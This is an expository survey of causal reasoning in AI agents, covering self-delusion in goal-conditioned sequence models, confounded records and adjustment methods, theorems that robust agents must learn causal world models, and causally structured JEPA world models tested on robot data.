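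Recordings can't replace the expert in this scheme, because if the network opens a different box from the one opened in the recording, the recording doesn't show what happens next. Another recording might begin with that action, but it may come from a round with a different θ. This difficulty would remain even if the dataset contained every possible sequence, and Ortega and colleagues describe it as an open problem.

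### Conditioning on success

Some agents choose their actions by conditioning on a goal. The user specifies a high score, and a sequence model generates the actions that tend to accompany such scores in its training data. Ortega and colleagues point out that picking the goal is also an action, so conditioning on the goal can also give the model false information about θ.

Suppose a commuter has two routes. The main road always takes 30 minutes. The shortcut takes 20 minutes if a level crossing is open and 60 if it is closed, each on half of all mornings, and the commuter can't check in advance. The model trains on drivers who chose their route by tossing a coin. If the user asks for a 20-minute trip, the model picks the shortcut every time, because every 20-minute trip in the data used it. Conditioning on a 20-minute trip also raises the model's probability that the crossing is open to 100%,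 but the crossing is still closed on half of all mornings, so the shortcut takes 40 minutes on average.

These records are not confounded, because the drivers' coin tosses had nothing to do with the crossing. A planner that averaged the recorded outcomes for each route would choose the main road. The delusion comes entirely from treating the user's wish as a fact about the morning.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a related failure in which the hidden factor is how well the agent will play later. In one example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. The players in the training data choose at random, so they win only a quarter of the games they start with a diamond. As a result,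 only one in three winning games starts with a diamond.

A model conditioned on winning therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would always follow with two more diamonds. It wins two thirds of its games when it could win all of them. In effect, it plays its first card as though a random player would play the rest.

Retraining the model on its own winning games raises the share of diamond openings to a half, then two thirds, then four fifths. Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining converges to an optimal policy in any finite game with a fixed length, provided the original policy gives every action some chance. They also tried it on tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, counting a draw as half a win. When the model moved first, two rounds of retraining raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83.

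### When conditioning does no harm

Self-delusion can't arise if the model observes θ, because someone who can see the prize learns nothing more from the expert's choice of box. Real observations rarely include everything relevant, but rich ones include most of it. If a camera shows ice on the road, a model can infer little more from the driver slowing down. For this reason, Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to be negligible in many domains.

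Conditioning is also harmless in the usual reinforcement learning setup, where the action is an input that selects the transition distribution T(next | s, a). The model assigns no probability to the action itself, so the factor P(a | θ) never appears and the planner's choice can't count as evidence. Models that generate actions and observations in one sequence lack this protection, and so might a monitor that treats a proposed action as a clue about its surroundings.

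### Evidence from trained networks

Douglas and colleagues tested self-delusion directly in a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. The network had to open a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct settings in every game, and the correct settings of the other five changed at random. The training data came from experts who knew the whole code and never failed. The network could learn the ten fixed settings but had to guess the rest. It predicted that its guesses would open the lock anyway.

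The researchers measured a gap of 1.39 between the predicted chance of success and the true one, on a scale where 0 means no gap. They then trained the network on its own games, with the failures labelled as failures, and the gap fell to 0.18. The network found the right code about as often as before, in 17% of games compared with 16%. As the theory predicts, retraining removed most of the false confidence without supplying the missing information.

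Chatbots are also trained on their own outputs, which Douglas and colleagues suggest may reduce self-delusion. In their example of self-delusion, a model guesses that a paper's author is called Maxwell and then treats its guess as a reason to keep using that name. They did not test this suggestion in a language model, and the more recent evidence from larger models is indirect.

To treat its own words as interventions, a model needs to distinguish them from text written by others. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that chat models make this distinction. They had five large models read answers written by themselves and by the others. Every model predicted the next word more confidently when reading its own text. The effect was absent in models with about two billion parameters and grew with size. It was also absent in a model that had been trained to predict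 text but not to act as an assistant.

This shows that the larger models contain the necessary information, but not how they use it. A model's greater confidence after its own words could mean that it correctly treats them as its own actions, but self-delusion would also produce that confidence. Telling these apart would require checking the confidence against facts that the model had guessed, as the padlock test did.

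*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) reports behaviour that resembles the slot-machine runs. The study tested six small language models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, as agents that call software tools. After a call failed, the agent's transcript contained the call and the error message. The average probability the models assigned to the failed call, among four candidates, rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

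Most of this seems to be copying. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, 83% of the effect remained. That result also fits self-delusion, because a deluded agent would take the presence of the call as a sign that it was the right one. But replacing the exact text of the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect, which suggests that the repeated string matters more than any inference from it. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, since the model was then back in the situation that had produced the mistake. The finding matters for anyone building agents, but it is weak evidence for self-delusion.

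### Records made by someone who knew more

An action-conditioned predictor can learn the wrong transition even if it never treats the planner's choice as evidence. If it trains on the expert's rounds with the boxes, it learns that opening either box yields a prize with probability 1, because every box opened in those rounds contained one. Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion unrelated to this problem of confounded observations. "Unrelated" seems a little strong, since both problems begin with a hidden θ, but they do need different remedies. Treating one's own actions as interventions prevents self-delusion if the model of the environment is right, but it doesn't correct a model that has learned the wrong effects.

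A medical example shows how large the damage can be. Half of the patients with an illness have a severe form and half have a mild one. Doctors can tell which form a patient has, but the records do not include it.

| | Share who receive treatment | Survival with treatment | Survival without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| Mild | 10% | 95% | 90% |

The treatment helps both groups. However, 90% of the treated patients are severe cases, and 90% of the untreated patients are mild ones. The survival rates in the records are therefore

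with treatment: 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 95% = 63.5%

without treatment: 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 90% = 85%

so the treatment appears to kill people. If someone set the treatment without regard to severity, each group would make up half the patients on either side:

do(treat): 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 95% = 77.5%

do(don't treat): 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 90% = 65%

A planner that relies on the records will treat nobody, and 65% of its patients will survive, compared with 74.25% under the doctors who produced the records.

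The usual safeguards don't help. A larger dataset only makes the estimates of 63.5% and 85% more precise. Testing the model on unseen records doesn't expose the error, because those records come from the same doctors and the model predicts them very well. Exactly half of all patients receive the treatment, so the data don't lack variety.

*Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (Gasse, Grasset et al., 2021) gives a driving example. Human drivers have a wider view than a robot car's camera. They brake when they see someone waiting to cross, and the pedestrian enters the camera's view a moment later. A model trained on the camera footage could learn that braking makes pedestrians appear in front of the car, and a planner designed to avoid pedestrians would then never brake.

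### Why an agent's own experience is already causal

An agent that learns from its own actions avoids this problem without any causal modeling. Schulte and Poupart argue that such an agent has access to everything that influenced its choice, because its policy used only information the agent had. No hidden factor can therefore have influenced both the action and the outcome. The outcome also cannot have caused the action, because it came later.

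They illustrate the argument with a sports team. A player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal, and the shot goes in if the goalkeeper is injured. An injured player's shot never goes in. The player and the goalkeeper are each healthy half the time. A coach who can't tell who is injured sees half of the close-range shots go in. If the coach ordered every player near the goal to shoot, only a quarter of the shots would go in, because half of those players would be injured. Players learning from their own shots know whether they are healthy, and a healthy player's shot has a one-half chance of going in whether the coach observes it or orders it.

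The argument also applies to data that the agent collected under earlier versions of its policy, as long as those versions used the same observations. It covers other people's data too when nothing is hidden, as in Go, so AlphaGo could safely begin by learning from the games of human masters. Schulte and Poupart conclude that observing and intervening differ only when an agent learns offline about a new policy, from someone else's behaviour, in an environment it can only partly see. Some questions about the past are an exception. For example, an agent needs a causal model to work out whether a patient who died after treatment would have lived without it, even if the agent chose the treatment.

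Exploration is therefore the most dependable remedy, and randomised medical trials work on the same principle. In the example above, a trial with about 200 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting that treatment is better. But the agent must be free to try every action at least occasionally, and Gasse and colleagues note that medicine and driving seldom allow purely exploratory experiments. The alternatives try to estimate an action's effect from existing records, and each relies on an assumption instead of experiments.

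### Adjusting for recorded causes

If the doctors had recorded the severity of each case, the formula given earlier for do(a) would produce the right answer, with severity in place of u. Statisticians call this the adjustment formula. The 77.5% above comes from this formula, which weights the survival rate for each severity by the proportion of all patients who had that severity.

Adjustment assumes that the records include enough of the shared causes of the action and the outcome to remove the link those causes create between them. The data can't confirm this, because they don't include the unrecorded causes. Adjustment also needs coverage, which here means data on both treated and untreated patients at each level of severity. Driving data should therefore include what the driver could see as well as what the car's camera recorded.

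A second formula, called front-door adjustment, can work when severity is missing from the records, provided they include an intermediate step through which the treatment has its whole effect. The level of a drug in the blood might be such a step. The analyst estimates how treatment changes the blood level and how the blood level changes survival among patients with the same treatment, then combines the two estimates. The method fails if severity directly affects the blood level, which is quite possible because very ill patients may clear the drug more slowly.

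In *Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data*, Wang, Yang and Wang (2020) combine both kinds of adjustment with exploration. They measure an agent's regret, the total reward it loses while learning compared with the best policy that can't see the confounder. For models that are linear in a known set of features, they prove that adjusted records reduce the regret, multiplying it by a factor that approaches zero as the records become more informative. The proof assumes that one of the two adjustments is valid.

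### Proxies and inferred confounders

When nobody has recorded the confounder, other measurements may still contain information about it. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, use a patient's previous and current observations as proxies for a hidden risk profile. If each risk profile produces a distinct pattern of observations, one can write linear equations that link the patterns to the profiles and solve them without seeing the profiles. The solution requires certain matrices of probabilities to be invertible.

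The method also works only if the hidden factor persists from one step to the next. If the factor changes at random at every step, the previous observation carries no information about its present value.

Venkatesh and Malikopoulos tested the method in a simulated intensive care unit with four recorded health states and a low or high risk profile. The resulting policy earned about 1.4% more reward than one that took the records at face value. Its rollouts were also closer to the true course of patients' health from the second step on.

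The correction applies only to the reward, so the transition model still averages over the hidden profiles in the proportions that the doctors' choices produced. The guarantee also doesn't strictly cover the simulation, because the proof inverts tables and only square tables have the inverse it needs. Four health states and two risk profiles make eight full states, so one of those tables has eight rows and four columns.

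Another approach is to have a network infer the confounder from a longer history. *Causal World Models by Unsupervised Deconfounding of Physical Dynamics* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) applied this to simulated balls whose masses and friction were invisible. One network uses the balls' motion to summarise whatever stays constant about each of them. The predictor uses this summary to predict what would have happened if one ball had started elsewhere or been absent. Its predictions were more accurate than those of an ordinary world model in scenes with two to six balls. Agents given the summary also solved more tasks within 50 attempts in a set of physics puzzles.

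These hidden quantities influence how the balls move but not anybody's choice of action. The experiments therefore show that a network can recover a hidden cause of the dynamics, which is useful when friction or weight changes, but not that it could recover the severity of illness that guided a doctor's decision. The theorem in the paper assumes an estimate that converges to the true confounder, and obtaining one is the hard part. Each training example also pairs what happened with what would have happened after a change, and nobody can record both outside a simulator.

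### Bounds and a few experiments

The weakest assumption is to claim nothing about the confounder and accept a range in place of a number. Gasse and colleagues derive such ranges for whole sequences of actions. For a single decision they reduce to

P(a) · P(y | a) ≤ P(y | do(a)) ≤ P(a) · P(y | a) + 1 − P(a)

where P(a) is how often the action occurs in the records and y is the outcome. Patients who received the treatment would have fared the same if a planner had ordered it. The records don't show how everyone else would have fared, so the lower bound assumes that none of them would have survived and the upper bound that all of them would. In the medical example, where P(a) is 0.5 for both choices, this gives:

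| | Survival in the records | Lower bound | Upper bound | True effect of intervening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 63.5% | 31.75% | 81.75% | 77.5% |
| Don't treat | 85% | 42.5% | 92.5% | 65% |

The true values lie inside the ranges, but the ranges overlap, so they don't show which action is better. Without further assumptions, ranges of this kind always overlap, because the upper bound for one action is at least the share of cases in which people chose the other, and the other action's lower bound is at most that share. The bounds can keep a planner from relying on misleading records, but they can't be used on their own to identify the better action.

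Records of another agent's actions become more useful when combined with a small number of experiments. Gasse and colleagues imagine a colour-blind person facing a door with two buttons. Button A opens the door when a light is red, which is 60% of the time, and button B opens it when the light is green. Someone who can see the light, and who usually but not always presses the right button, succeeds on 77% of their presses of A and 80% of their presses of B. B looks slightly better in these records, but for someone who can't see the light, A works 60% of the time and B only 40%.

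The bounds put button A's success rate between 54% and 84%, and button B's between 24% and 94%. Suppose the colour-blind person then tries each button ten times and, by bad luck, finds that both work half the time. The bounds rule out 50% for A, so the estimate for A rises to 54% while B's stays at 50%, making A the better choice.

Gasse and colleagues turned this reasoning into a learning method. They fit one model with a hidden variable to the records and the experiments together. The environment's dynamics must be the same in both, and only the rule for choosing actions may differ. On the door problem and a slightly harder puzzle, with 512 recorded samples, the method learned accurate dynamics from fewer experiments than a model that ignored the records or one that pooled the two sources as if nothing were hidden. Both puzzles are small enough for the model to store its probabilities in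 tables, so it is unclear how well the method would work with a neural network learning from video.

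## The theorem that agents robust to change must have learned a causal model

The remedies for confounding use data to estimate what an action will do. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) instead asked what an agent must know if it already copes well when its environment changes. They proved that, at least for a simple class of decisions, it must know what causes what, and can't rely on habits and correlations alone. Anyone who knew such an agent's goal, and how it would act after every change in a very large set, could work out the causal structure of its environment.

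### Diagrams, regret and local interventions

The theorem describes a decision problem with a causal influence diagram, a causal diagram with three kinds of node. Chance nodes are the variables of the environment, the decision node is the agent's choice, and the utility node is the score the agent tries to maximise. Arrows into the decision node come from what the agent can observe. In one of Richens and Everitt's examples, the chance nodes are two diseases that a doctor can't observe directly, the decision is whether to give a painkiller, and the utility is the relief it brings minus its cost.

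Regret here is the gap between the agent's expected utility and that of the best possible policy.

A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's value. It might set the variable to a fixed value (curing a disease), shift it by a set amount (moving an object ten centimetres to the left) or swap yes and no. An experimenter can specify these changes without knowing the causal structure. A mixture applies one of several local interventions at random with known probabilities, like a drug that cures 60% of patients. With mixtures, an experimenter can produce any probability distribution over the environment's variables. Richens and Everitt also count hiding some of the agent's observations as a local intervention.

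The agent is told which change has occurred, but gets no practice in the changed environment. Telling it makes its task easier and the theorem stronger. An agent that succeeds without being told could also succeed if told, by ignoring the information, so it needs at least as much knowledge as an agent that is told.

Richens and Everitt make two main assumptions. The decision must not influence any part of the environment that affects the utility. The best policy must also depend on how the environment behaves. If the painkiller were always the right choice, a doctor could prescribe perfectly without knowing anything about disease.

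### From good decisions to a causal model and back

If an agent has zero regret under every mixture of local interventions, its policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence the utility, including variables that influence it only through what the agent observes. This holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions require finely tuned parameters. For example, a variable might change the spread of the utility but leave its average exactly the same, so that the best decision never depends on that variable.

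Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also consider an agent whose regret is at most δ under every mixture. Its policies determine an approximate causal model. When δ is small, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ. The recovered graph may miss some weak influences, but every arrow it contains is correct.

They also prove the converse, that a causal model that includes all common causes is enough to find the best policy after any such change, for any utility defined on the same variables. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the regret grows in proportion to the error. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) applies this idea to planning over several steps when the planner doesn't know which change has occurred. Its planner keeps a probability for each combination of hidden state and possible change. The best achievable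 score is still a piecewise linear, convex function of those probabilities, a property that standard planning methods for partly hidden environments use.

### Reading a probability off a switching point

The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's best decision changes. Suppose an agent has to guess whether the soil in a greenhouse is moist or dry without seeing it. It scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. When the blind is down, the soil is moist with probability p, and we want to find p from the agent's guesses.

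If someone lowers the blind, the agent guesses "moist". If someone dries the soil with a heater, it guesses "dry". We now mix the two interventions, so that someone lowers the blind with probability q and otherwise uses the heater. The agent knows q but not which of the two happened. Its chances of being right are

guessing "moist": q · p

guessing "dry": 1 − q · p

These are equal when q · p = ½. A perfect agent guesses "dry" below that point and "moist" above it. If it switches at q = 0.625, then p = 1 / (2 × 0.625) = 0.8.

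We can do the same with the blind up. The agent now guesses "dry", so the second intervention has to be watering the soil. If the switch comes at q = 5/9, the soil is dry with probability 0.9 and moist with probability 0.1. Lowering the blind raises the probability of moist soil from 0.1 to 0.8, so there must be an arrow from the blind to the soil. There can't also be an arrow from the soil to the blind, because these diagrams cannot contain loops.

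In a larger diagram, the proof starts with the variables that directly affect the utility, then finds their causes, and continues upstream. At each stage, interventions hold the other variables fixed, so only a direct cause can change the probability. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains the intuition as this kind of induction.

Regret makes the switching point less precise. If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.1, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.5625 and q = 0.6875, so our estimate of p could be anything from 0.73 to 0.89. Halving this limit to 0.05 roughly halves the range of estimates, to between 0.76 and 0.84.

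Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. Even when they let the regret reach 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the method found the right causal direction in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for random guessing. They made the agents by calculating the best policy and adding mistakes up to the permitted regret, rather than by training networks. The simulation therefore tests the recovery method but not whether training can produce an agent this robust.

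### What the agent must have learned

Here, "learned a causal model" means only that someone could calculate the model from the agent's policies. An enormous table listing the right decision for every change would meet the conditions, though nothing in it would look like a model. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a network has a separate component that represents causes, or that it uses one to plan.

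One could also object that the assumption already contains most of the conclusion, since an agent that responds correctly to every intervention has in effect answered many causal questions. Richens and Everitt later made a similar point in a footnote to a 2025 paper with David Abel and Alexis Bellot. They wrote that assuming low regret under interventions amounts to assuming a causal model from the start, so researchers who use such behaviour as evidence of a world model risk arguing in a circle. I think this objection weakens the theorem less than it seems to, because the agent's answers concern only its own decisions, while the recovered model also contains the relations between hidden variables.

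The theorem also assumes the agent is robust to a far larger set of changes than any real agent has had to face. The set includes interventions on every variable that matters, even ones the agent can't see. Richens and Everitt expect robustness to a smaller set to require part of the causal model, but they don't prove it. The theorem doesn't cover some changes, such as a new variable appearing or a change in which cases reach the agent.

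The theorem also doesn't show that training will produce a causal model. As in the example of the prize and the frog, the same records can fit a causal arrow in either direction, and without further assumptions no method can then learn from them to cope with every change. Data from changed environments can help. For instance, if a disease causes a symptom, changing the disease alters how common the symptom is, so even data on the symptom alone can reveal the arrow's direction.

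Earlier results had not settled whether agents need a causal model to be robust to change. Transportability theory described which causal knowledge a learner needs in a new environment, but only for learners whose assumptions are all causal. Neural networks also rely on non-causal assumptions, which might have been enough for them to adapt without a causal model. The "good regulator" theorem of 1970 did not settle the question either, despite its reputation for proving that every good controller contains a model of what it controls. John Wentworth pointed out in 2021 that its conditions are so weak that a policy which always takes the same action can count as the model.

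### Decisions that change the environment

The greenhouse agent only guesses, whereas a robot or a car changes its surroundings, and its reward depends on those changes. The 2024 theorem does not cover such cases, including ordinary Markov decision processes, the standard setting of reinforcement learning, in which actions change the state and the state affects later rewards. Richens and Everitt expected that this restriction mainly simplified the proofs.

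In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved that agents able to adapt to such changes must have learned the causal model even when their actions affect the environment. Their method also works for some environments with several agents. A single robust agent can be enough to reveal the whole causal model, which can then be used to calculate the best policies for the others.

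In a workshop version by Ceriscioli and Mohan, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, the extension requires a perfect agent, meaning one with zero regret, and the user must supply the direct effects of the decision. In one example, an agent controls a sprinkler. It knows the month, which affects the chance of rain, and it earns reward for wet grass but loses some for using the sprinkler. The method could infer the chance of rain in each month from the agent's policies, but the user would have to specify how rain and the sprinkler wet the grass.

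This requirement is easier to meet when decisions are made in sequence. The user then supplies only the effects that occur within the same time step, and the method recovers the effects on the next step, which are the ones a world model predicts. Computation is a bigger obstacle because it grows exponentially with the number of variables. For 20 yes-or-no variables, one term in the worst-case estimate is 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, times other factors.

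### Many goals in one environment

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. They respond to an old argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal one.

The environment has a finite number of states, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent can fully observe the current state, and every state must be reachable from every other. A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next time step or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into a sequence, and the agent may have a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a combined goal, n,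 is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

The agent doesn't have to succeed every time. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, one can recover an estimate of P from the agent's policy with an error of at most

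√( 2 · P · (1 − P) / ((n − 1) · (1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 for n = 101 and 0.022 for n = 1,001. For any failure rate below 1, this bound approaches zero as the goals get deeper. An agent that can pursue very long goals must therefore have learned accurate transition probabilities, even if it succeeds much less often than the best possible agent.

The recovery method again looks for a switching point. Suppose we want the probability that pressing a button opens a door. We ask the agent to return to the button and press it 100 times, and let it choose between two goals:

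- the door opens at most r times;
- the door opens more than r times.

The agent's behaviour shows which goal it has chosen. As r rises from zero, a perfect agent switches from the second goal to the first when r reaches the median number of openings. If it switches at r = 30, the probability is about 0.3. The agent's mistakes make the switching point less precise here too.

By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is short-sighted, pursuing only goals that must be met at the next step, even a perfect policy places no useful limits on the transition probabilities. To turn on a lamp in one step, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. It would press the same switch whether that worked 51% or 90% of the time, as long as every alternative was worse.

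The method was tested on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every trained agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The average error in the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of goals the agents could handle. So the method may tolerate imperfect agents better than the theorem guarantees, although the test environment was small and artificial.

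### What the two models contain

The model recovered in 2025 is T(next | s, a), the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Because the agent sees the whole state, T gives the effects of intervening on its actions, which is what a planner needs as long as the environment stays the same.

The causal model in the 2024 paper also includes how variables in the environment affect one another. Suppose temperature and humidity always change together in the same time step. The transition probabilities could be identical whether temperature drives humidity or humidity drives temperature, so an agent with a fixed set of actions can plan without knowing which is true. If someone then installs a humidifier, the two possibilities lead to different predictions. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new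 goals in a familiar one.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) derives a similar limit from weaker assumptions. The agent may choose at random, and its regret only has to be low on average over a set of test goals. One can then recover the effects of the agent's own actions, but generally not the causal relations between variables that change at the same time. Even a perfect transition model isn't enough to determine what would have happened in a particular past case if the agent had acted differently.

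The weaker assumptions give a weaker guarantee. Nayebi's limit on the model's error shrinks as goals get deeper, except for a part that depends only on the average regret. With an average regret of 5%, the limit never falls below about 0.05, however deep the goals. The limit also applies only to the error averaged over all transitions, so the model could be badly wrong about a few dangerous ones.

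Nayebi also covers environments that the agent sees only in part, which Richens and colleagues had left open. If two histories end with the same observation but require opposite, confident predictions, an agent with low enough regret must remember the difference. For instance, a car's camera may show the same parked van in two cases, but in one a pedestrian has just walked behind it. The result holds only if the test goals depend on the difference, so an agent that never has to predict where pedestrians will appear doesn't need to remember them.

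### What follows for safety

If a planner's model gets an important causal relation wrong, the 2024 theorem implies that some change in the environment would make the planner perform badly. The theorem doesn't show which change this is, how likely it is or whether the result would be dangerous. Passing tests under a handful of changes is therefore weak evidence that a model is causally correct.

Good performance here means performing well by the agent's own utility, so the recovered model covers only variables that influence that utility. A delivery robot whose utility depends only on speed may have no reason to learn what injures pedestrians. An agent with a harmful goal would also need causal knowledge to pursue that goal reliably. Richens and Everitt point out that a causal model can serve any objective defined on its variables, so the causal knowledge that makes an agent robust does not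 limit how it uses that robustness.

The theorem also offers some hope for oversight. Some proposed definitions of harm and deception require a causal model. Richens and Everitt argue that a sufficiently robust agent must already have learned one, and that others could extract it, in response to critics who doubt that anyone could learn such a model for realistic settings. Richens and colleagues similarly suggest extracting a world model from a capable agent that has no explicit one, and using it to check the agent's plans.

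This is far from practical. The number of test goals in the 2025 proof grows with n, with the number of actions and with the square of the number of states. For 20 states, five actions and n = 50, that is about 100,000 goals, and if the states were camera images, there would be vastly more than 20 of them. The proof also requires that every state be reachable from every other, which rules out permanent damage, such as a crash that destroys the robot.

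The recovered model can also miss rare accidents. Suppose an action causes a crash once in 1,000 times, and the agent's maximum failure rate is 10%. If the agent can handle goals n = 1,001 steps deep, the error limit is about 0.0015. This is larger than the crash probability of 0.001, so the model could put the risk at zero. To guarantee an estimate within 10% of the true risk, the agent would have to handle goals about 222,000 steps deep.

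## Building causal structure into the model

If robust agents need causal knowledge, it makes sense to design world models that represent different causes with separate variables. Suppose one number in the latent state gives the position of a robot arm and another gives the position of a block that it pushes. If the table under the block becomes slippery, only the rule for the second number changes. In an ordinary encoder, each number may mix the two positions, so the same change would make both rules wrong. In theory, separate variables should therefore help a model cope with new conditions. Whether they help with planning is less clear, because a planner may do just as well with mixed variables.

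### What it takes to separate the variables

Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, work out when a JEPA can recover the true variables of its environment. They assume that there are d variables, s₁ to s_d, which change and produce observations as follows:

next sᵢ = fᵢ(parents of sᵢ, a, noiseᵢ)

observation = g(s)

The parents of a variable are the variables whose previous values affect it. The theory assumes that the noise terms are independent of one another, of the previous state and of the action, which rules out the kind of confounders that made treatment look harmful in the medical example.

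The training loss has two terms:

loss = −E[log p(next z | z, a)] − λ · H(z)

The first term rewards the predictor for giving a high probability to the latent state that actually follows. H(z) is the entropy, which measures how widely the latent states are spread. Rewarding it prevents collapse. Every latent number must lie between 0 and 1, because otherwise the encoder could raise the entropy without limit by stretching its outputs. The predictor must also forecast each latent number separately, given the previous state and the action.

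Liu and colleagues prove that the best encoder recovers the variables, up to relabelling and a separate distortion of each one, if two conditions hold. The third latent number might be the block's angle on a stretched scale, but it can't be a blend of angle and position. The first condition is that g is smooth and invertible, so every observation must reveal the whole state, which rules out cases like a pedestrian hidden behind a van. The second is that the actions affect the variables in sufficiently varied ways, which for d variables requires 2d + 1 suitably different actions, or five for two variables and 21 for ten.

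### Why the actions have to differ

Take two variables that drift back towards zero at the same rate, each with its own bell-curve noise of the same size. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

u = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

v = (s₁ − s₂) / √2

The mixtures u and v also drift back towards zero with independent noise. A model that uses them predicts just as well as one that uses s₁ and s₂, and its latent states are just as spread out, so neither term of the loss distinguishes the true variables from the mixtures. If every action has the same effect, more data won't help the model find the true variables.

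Actions that push the variables by different amounts aren't enough either. An action that raises s₁ by 1 raises u and v by about 0.71 each, and the predictor learns those two pushes. But if another action raises the variance of the noise in s₁ from 1 to 4, the noise in u and the noise in v have a covariance of (4 − 1) / 2 = 1.5. A predictor that forecasts u and v separately then no longer fits the data, while one that forecasts the original variables separately still does.

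The proof has to rule out nonlinear mixtures of the latent variables as well as rotations. This involves 2d unknowns for each pair of latent variables. Comparing one action with a baseline action gives one equation, so the proof needs the baseline and 2d other actions.

With Gaussian noise, the condition can hold only if the actions change both the mean and the variance of the variables. This is a demanding requirement for a robot, whose motor commands may move a joint without making its motion much noisier.

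The theorem also requires λ to be greater than 1, and its proof then applies only if the latent numbers are statistically independent of one another at each moment. Since they match the true variables one for one, the true variables must be independent too, which is unlikely if some of them affect others. Setting λ to exactly 1 removes the need for independence, and the rest of the argument seems to hold unchanged.

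### When a rotation does no harm

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove a weaker result for a world without actions. Its variables are independent, follow a bell curve and change by the rule

next s = ρ · s + √(1 − ρ²) · noise.

LeJEPA trains an encoder to give consecutive observations similar latent states while keeping the overall distribution of latent states a bell curve. The best encoder recovers the variables up to a rotation or reflection, because nonlinear features would make consecutive latent states less similar. A feature that is linear in the variables has a correlation of ρ with its own next value, while a quadratic feature has a correlation of only ρ² (0.81 when ρ is 0.9).

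For many planners, it is enough to recover the true state up to a rotation. Klindt and colleagues prove that if rotating the state leaves the costs unchanged, the best plan in the rotated latent state is also the best plan in the true one. LeWorldModel uses such a cost, the squared distance to a goal. Separate variables become useful when a cost depends on one of them, such as the height of a gripper, or when one mechanism changes and the others don't.

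The kind of training data also matters. In a simulated two-joint arm, an encoder trained on randomly sampled poses recovered 95% of the variance in the joint angles. An encoder trained on recordings of agents pursuing goals never recovered more than 50%. The researchers then drew straight lines in latent space between 30 pairs of start and goal images. The first encoder's lines corresponded to nearly the shortest paths for the arm, and the second encoder's lines to longer paths. The researchers found these paths by looking up recorded frames near each line, so the test didn't involve choosing actions.

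### A-JEPA on unfamiliar robots

Liu and colleagues turned their theory into a system called A-JEPA. For each number in the latent state, it predicts a mean that depends on the previous state and the action, and a variance that depends on the action. Entropy is hard to measure directly, so a substitute term penalises the predictor for giving high probability to latent states taken from other transitions.

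The researchers first tested the method on artificial systems that met the theorem's assumptions about the environment. They scored recovery by the average correlation between each true variable and its matching latent number. With five variables, the score was 0.86 for five action settings and 0.96 for fifty. The theorem requires 11 settings, so fairly good recovery is possible without meeting that condition. Recovery got worse when actions changed only the averages or only the variances, as the theory predicts. The score fell to 0.53 as the researchers hid more of the observation. Recovery was best with weights of 0.51 for prediction and 0.49 for the entropy substitute, and it was poor whenever the substitute had more weight than prediction. The best weights correspond roughly to a λ just below 1, although the theorem assumes a λ above 1.

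On four simulated control tasks with camera images, A-JEPA's latent numbers matched the true variables better than those of LeWorldModel and PLDM, an earlier JEPA. The other two models had mostly kept the information but mixed it across their latent numbers. In a cube-moving task, a small network could reconstruct the true state almost perfectly from PLDM's latent state (R² of 0.989), but the individual latent numbers had an average correlation of only 0.485 with the true variables.

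The test of unseen mechanisms used RoboNet, a collection of recordings from different robots. The models trained on three kinds of robot arm, then predicted the latent states of two others, Franka and Sawyer, without further training. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and an R² of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average.

| Model | Franka, 1 step | Franka, 20 steps | Sawyer, 1 step | Sawyer, 20 steps |
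|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-JEPA | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| PLDM | 0.45 | −8.73 | 0.68 | −13.32 |

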